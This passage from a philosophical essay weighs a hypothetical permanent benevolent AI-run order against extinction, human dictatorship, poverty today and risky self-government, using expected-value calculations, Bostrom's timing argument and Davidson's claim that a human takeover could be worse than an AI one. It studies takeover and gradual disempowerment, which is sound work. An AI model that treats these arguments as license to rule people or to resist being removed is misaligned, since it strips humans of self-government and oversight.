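"Human control" in such a code can mean control by very few people. Microsoft, for example, ranks an operator's policies above a user's instructions. If a government were the operator, its AI systems could obey every shutdown rule and Ines would still have no more power over the harbour than before.

The British proposal of 30 November 2026 comes closer to co-authorship. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham argues that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. He wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027 on a "Manchester Compact" with four parts: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check the developers' work, and AI serves the public good. The first part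 would protect human control, and the second and third would help give critics the independent information they need.

Britain's AI Security Institute doubts that anyone can yet guarantee such control, and sees "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Political agreement is also uncertain. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's position with that of President Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

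OpenAI's and Microsoft's rules and the first British guardrail would all forbid anyone to build the plain test order, since nobody could correct its systems or shut them down. They offer much less protection against a gradual loss of control like the harbour board's. Each system the board consulted could be honest, obedient and easy to switch off, but the board would never want to switch it off. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions is not enough, and they know of no concrete, plausible plan that would be enough.

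"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important work. Both measures would give up some of what AI could provide, and the more they gave up, the more firms and countries would gain by evading them. A harbour board that needed a barrier, for example, would have to keep paying engineers for worse plans than AI could produce for almost nothing, while the next town along the coast used AI and finished its barrier first.

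## How bad such a failure is beside collapse or human rule

When a harbour board keeps its own engineers, work is delayed and homes may flood. How much people should give up to govern themselves depends on what else they could have. Someone could accept every criticism of the test order and still choose it if the only alternatives were extinction, a dictatorship or more of the present.

### Extinction

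If humanity died out tomorrow, Ines would lose her mornings and her friends, and her two pupils would lose nearly their whole lives. These deaths can't be all that makes extinction terrible, because billions of people will die anyway, many of them horribly and too early. As Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, those ordinary deaths seem to differ in that other people will survive them. Some philosophers think this matters because so many flourishing lives could still follow ours. Unlike extinction, the test order leaves room for a great many of those lives.

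Measured by lost potential, such an order can look almost as bad as extinction. If it achieved 1 per cent of what was possible, it would lose 99 per cent of humanity's potential, and extinction would lose 100. Ord would probably call both existential catastrophes. That may fairly describe what humanity missed, but it is no reason for Ines to be indifferent between them.

### A harsh human tyranny

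Suppose a dictator takes over the world with an army of loyal AI systems. He jails his critics, starves a province that displeased him and expects flattery from everyone else. Anyone who cares about welfare will prefer the benevolent AI-run order. Republican theorists will say that people have a master either way, but they can still consider the dictator worse, since a slave with a cruel owner suffers beatings as well as slavery.

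If the dictator had machines for soldiers and officials, his regime might be as hard to remove as the systems in the test order. His mistakes would then last as long as theirs and do far more harm. Critics who want mistakes to be correctable would lose a reason they might once have had for preferring him, which is that his rule would end one day.

The choice may be between a takeover by humans and a takeover by an AI that nobody can guarantee will be kind. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks the human one would plausibly be worse, because people fall far short of their own moral standards, while current AI models are nicer, more patient, more honest and more selfless than people. He therefore expects future systems to meet human standards better than a randomly chosen person would. But he warns in Forethought's newsletter that future systems could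 be less nice, because they will get much more training for economic output and proportionally less in being helpful, honest and harmless.

Davidson presents this as a rough note, and the comparison is uncertain in both directions. People who seize power are probably more ruthless than a random person, which strengthens his case. But a chatbot's good behavior while its makers can switch it off is weak evidence of how an AI ruler would behave when nobody could switch it off.

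### The world as it is

Ines's complaint would puzzle many people today. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people, or one in ten, live on less than $3.00 a day, and that share has not changed since 2019. Nearly half of humanity lives on less than $8.30 a day.

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024. Cheap, proven treatments could have prevented most of these deaths, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026). WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026) reports that, across all ages, air pollution contributed to about 6.6 million deaths in 2021, and unsafe water and poor sanitation and hygiene contributed to 1.4 million in 2019. Adding these figures together would count some deaths twice.

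The test order would end the poverty and prevent nearly all the avoidable deaths. If child deaths stayed at their 2024 level, more than 24 million children whom existing treatments could have saved would die during a ten-year delay. A mother whose child is dying of malaria because there is no clinic nearby might well trade her vote for a cure, and few of us would blame her.

But these figures overstate how many lives would be lost by refusing the order, because people can save many of them without it. The World Bank's *Poverty* page puts the number of people in extreme poverty at around 2.3 billion in 1990, nearly three times today's figure, and that fall happened without AI rulers. Progress has since slowed, and the World Bank expects the number to be higher in 2030 than now unless growth per person picks up. Even so, variant A, where people can vote the systems out, would provide the same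 food and medicine as the plain test order. The deaths are therefore a strong reason to accept AI's help, but they don't justify denying people the power to remove it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what delay could cost people who are alive now. He assumes that they have forty years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching still raises life expectancy when

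(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only twenty years, the limit would fall to a third. Bostrom also allows for safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous. Waiting then often makes sense, but usually for a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

He thinks the old, the sick and the poor have reason to accept more risk than others, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. On this argument, many people can't be as patient about the test order as a critic who has clean water and a good doctor.

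Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his calculation, so extinction counts only as the deaths of people now living. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. His calculation also gives 1,400 years of life the same value whether people obey or govern themselves.

### A gamble on self-government

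Bostrom's limit is the risk worth taking to *get* superintelligence. Critics of the test order face the opposite problem, which is how much risk is worth taking to *avoid* being ruled by it. Suppose people could refuse the order and govern themselves, with some chance of wiping themselves out. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, where extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1, let

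- *T* be the value of the test order,
- *S* be the value of a self-governing future that survives, and
- *r* be the chance that trying for self-government ends in extinction.

The gamble is better than the order when (1 − *r*) × *S* > *T*, or

*r* < 1 − *T*/*S*.

If the order has 40 per cent of the best future's value and a self-governing future has 90 per cent, the limit is 1 − 40/90, or about 56 per cent. If the order has 85 per cent instead, the limit falls to about 6 per cent.

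| Value of the test order | Highest extinction risk worth taking if self-government has 90% | If self-government has only 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 83% |
| 40% | 56% | 33% |
| 85% | 6% | None |

Two people could therefore agree about every fact, including the chance of extinction, and still reach opposite verdicts. If that chance is one in five, someone who rates the AI-run order at 40 per cent should take the gamble, and someone who rates it at 85 per cent should refuse. The verdict depends almost entirely on how good a contented life is under rulers no one can remove, which is the question in dispute.

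The 90 per cent for self-government is also a generous estimate. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a society is unlikely to get most of the possible value unless people deliberately aim for it, and voters might aim for something else. If self-government would be worse than the AI-run order, it isn't worth any risk of extinction.

Someone unsure how good the order is could average its scores across different moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill do this for their common-sense utopia, which scores 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 on three equally likely views, for an average of about 0.53. If the test order had the same average, the highest risk worth taking for the 90 per cent future would be about 41 per cent.

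But averaging assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views, an assumption Moorhouse and MacAskill question. They compare two options to show how much this assumption matters. A cautious option has a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance each of eutopia and extinction. A bold one has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. With simple averaging, the bold option is far worse than extinction. With another method, the two are nearly level, and with a third, the bold option is much better.

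The bold option does so badly under simple averaging because one of the three views treats the worst possible future as 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good. The same problem could affect a gamble on self-government, which might end in permanent tyranny. Suppose the gamble has a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a 10 per cent chance of tyranny and an 80 per cent chance of a future worth 0.9. If the tyranny is as bad as the best future is good, the gamble is worth 0.72 − 0.1 = 0.62, which still beats an order worth 0.4. If the tyranny is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth −0.28, and people should prefer the order or even extinction. Tyranny may therefore be the worst risk of refusing the order, and critics who consider only extinction overlook it.

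### Objections to the calculation

The scores come from people's judgements about gambles, so the calculation doesn't give them an independent reason to gamble. Somebody who would be horrified to swap the test order for a 40 per cent chance of the best future should score that order above 40 per cent. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. Such caution also affects the scores, so two people who agree about what life in the order is like may score it differently if one is more cautious. The calculation can show that someone's judgements are inconsistent, but the person still has to decide which one to give up.

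Even a gamble with a good expected value may wrong the people whose lives are at stake. In a world of eight billion people, a 56 per cent risk of everyone dying means about four and a half billion expected deaths. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. But unlike a patient who has agreed to surgery, the billions of people facing this risk, some of them children, want different things and have not all agreed to it.

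None of the options has everyone's consent. A defender of the gamble can point out that Ines never agreed to the test order either, and that nobody asked the children who will die if it comes late. But people can object more strongly to some impositions than to others. Most of us would more easily forgive someone who left us in comfort without a vote than someone who risked our children's lives to get us one.

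Another objection is that a low score can hide how good a future is. Moorhouse calls this a "missing mood" in his own measure. The joy and discovery in a future at a tiny fraction of the maximum would be real, and might dwarf all the good that people have achieved so far. The fraction also depends on things that make no difference to anyone's life. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If value grows in proportion to resources, this discovery would have cut the score of an order confined to Earth to less than a billionth of what it was, without making Ines's day any less pleasant.

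Someone who accepts that view can reply that the extra galaxies make more happy lives possible, so there is more to lose by not settling them. This reply is consistent, but it has little to do with self-government, because the AI systems could settle those galaxies themselves and a democracy might prefer to stay on Earth.

Rights and legitimacy may not be measurable on the same scale as welfare. A republican might hold that the AI-run order wrongs people, and that risking their lives to escape it would wrong them too, without being able to quantify either wrong. This position is respectable, but it doesn't settle what to do if those are the only choices.

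A republican could instead say that freedom outranks any amount of welfare, but then people should accept a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction for a 0.1 per cent chance of living without a master. Hardly anyone believes this, so most republicans must either give freedom a limited weight or treat rights as constraints on what people may do to one another. Such constraints forbid some ways of setting up the order and some ways of escaping it, but they don't measure how bad the order is.

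### Fifty years or for ever

These comparisons assume that the order never ends. Suppose instead that the systems hand over power after fifty years, as required. For simplicity, assume also that humanity lasts another 10,000 years, and that value builds up evenly at 40 per cent of the best rate under the order and 90 per cent afterwards. The whole future is then worth 89.75 per cent of the best possible total. People should accept an extinction risk of no more than about 0.3 per cent to avoid the temporary order, compared with 56 per cent for the permanent one.

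Fifty years of such rule could also save a great many lives, so critics who mainly object that the order falls short might welcome it. But they would need to be confident that the rule would end. If it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming permanent, the highest risk worth taking to avoid it would rise to about 6 per cent. Bostrom warns that a brief pause in AI development could turn into a permanent ban. A temporary government could become permanent too, if people got out of practice at governing.

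The timing matters too, because more is decided in some periods than in others. Moorhouse and MacAskill think AI could make it possible to settle other star systems within decades, and that the first settlers would claim essentially all the resources humanity will ever have. If the order's fifty years fell in that period, the AI systems might divide up the galaxies and then give up power on schedule, so people would get their government back only after the largest decision in history had been made.

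A republican will care less about the average over 10,000 years. Under a fifty-year limit, someone who was forty when the order began and died at eighty-five would have had a master for the rest of his life, and his grandchildren's freedom would be little comfort. In variant B, where the founders approved the order eleven years before Ines was born, the same limit would have freed her at thirty-nine. A permanent order dominates far more people, but a temporary one would still be a master to those who lived under it.

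For a hedonist, the time limit could be the worst thing about the order. If human governments would bring back wars and epidemics, handing power to them would harm people for the sake of self-rule, which hedonists think has no value in itself. So although most critics of the test order would think a time limit improves it, some of its defenders would think it makes the order worse.

### What each critic has to claim

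By calling the order a failure, critics might mean that it falls short of what was possible, that it wrongs the people who live under it, or that it is worse than no future at all. People who think a good life needs agency and achievement only have to claim that it falls short, because Ines's life could have gone better. The same is true of people who want an order to stay open to correction, since they worry about what humanity may be missing.

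Republicans have to claim that the order wrongs people. Most advocates of co-authorship say the same, because they think Ines is entitled to a share in decisions about her town. Donahue comes closer to claiming that the order falls short, because the argument concerns a moral record that a people could have built but didn't. A defender who thinks that meeting needs is enough makes neither charge.

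All of these critics can call the order a failure without claiming that it is worse than extinction, just as we can say that a slave is wronged without saying that he would be better off dead. A critic would have to make the harsher claim only if she thought that a life without self-government was not worth living. That is hard to say of Ines's life, since she is looking forward to tomorrow's cello lesson.

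People who give overwhelming weight to preventing suffering are the most likely to prefer extinction to an uncertain future, because even a small chance of a terrible future may outweigh everything good. But the test order will never turn cruel, so they might even prefer it to self-government, which would always risk producing a tyrant.
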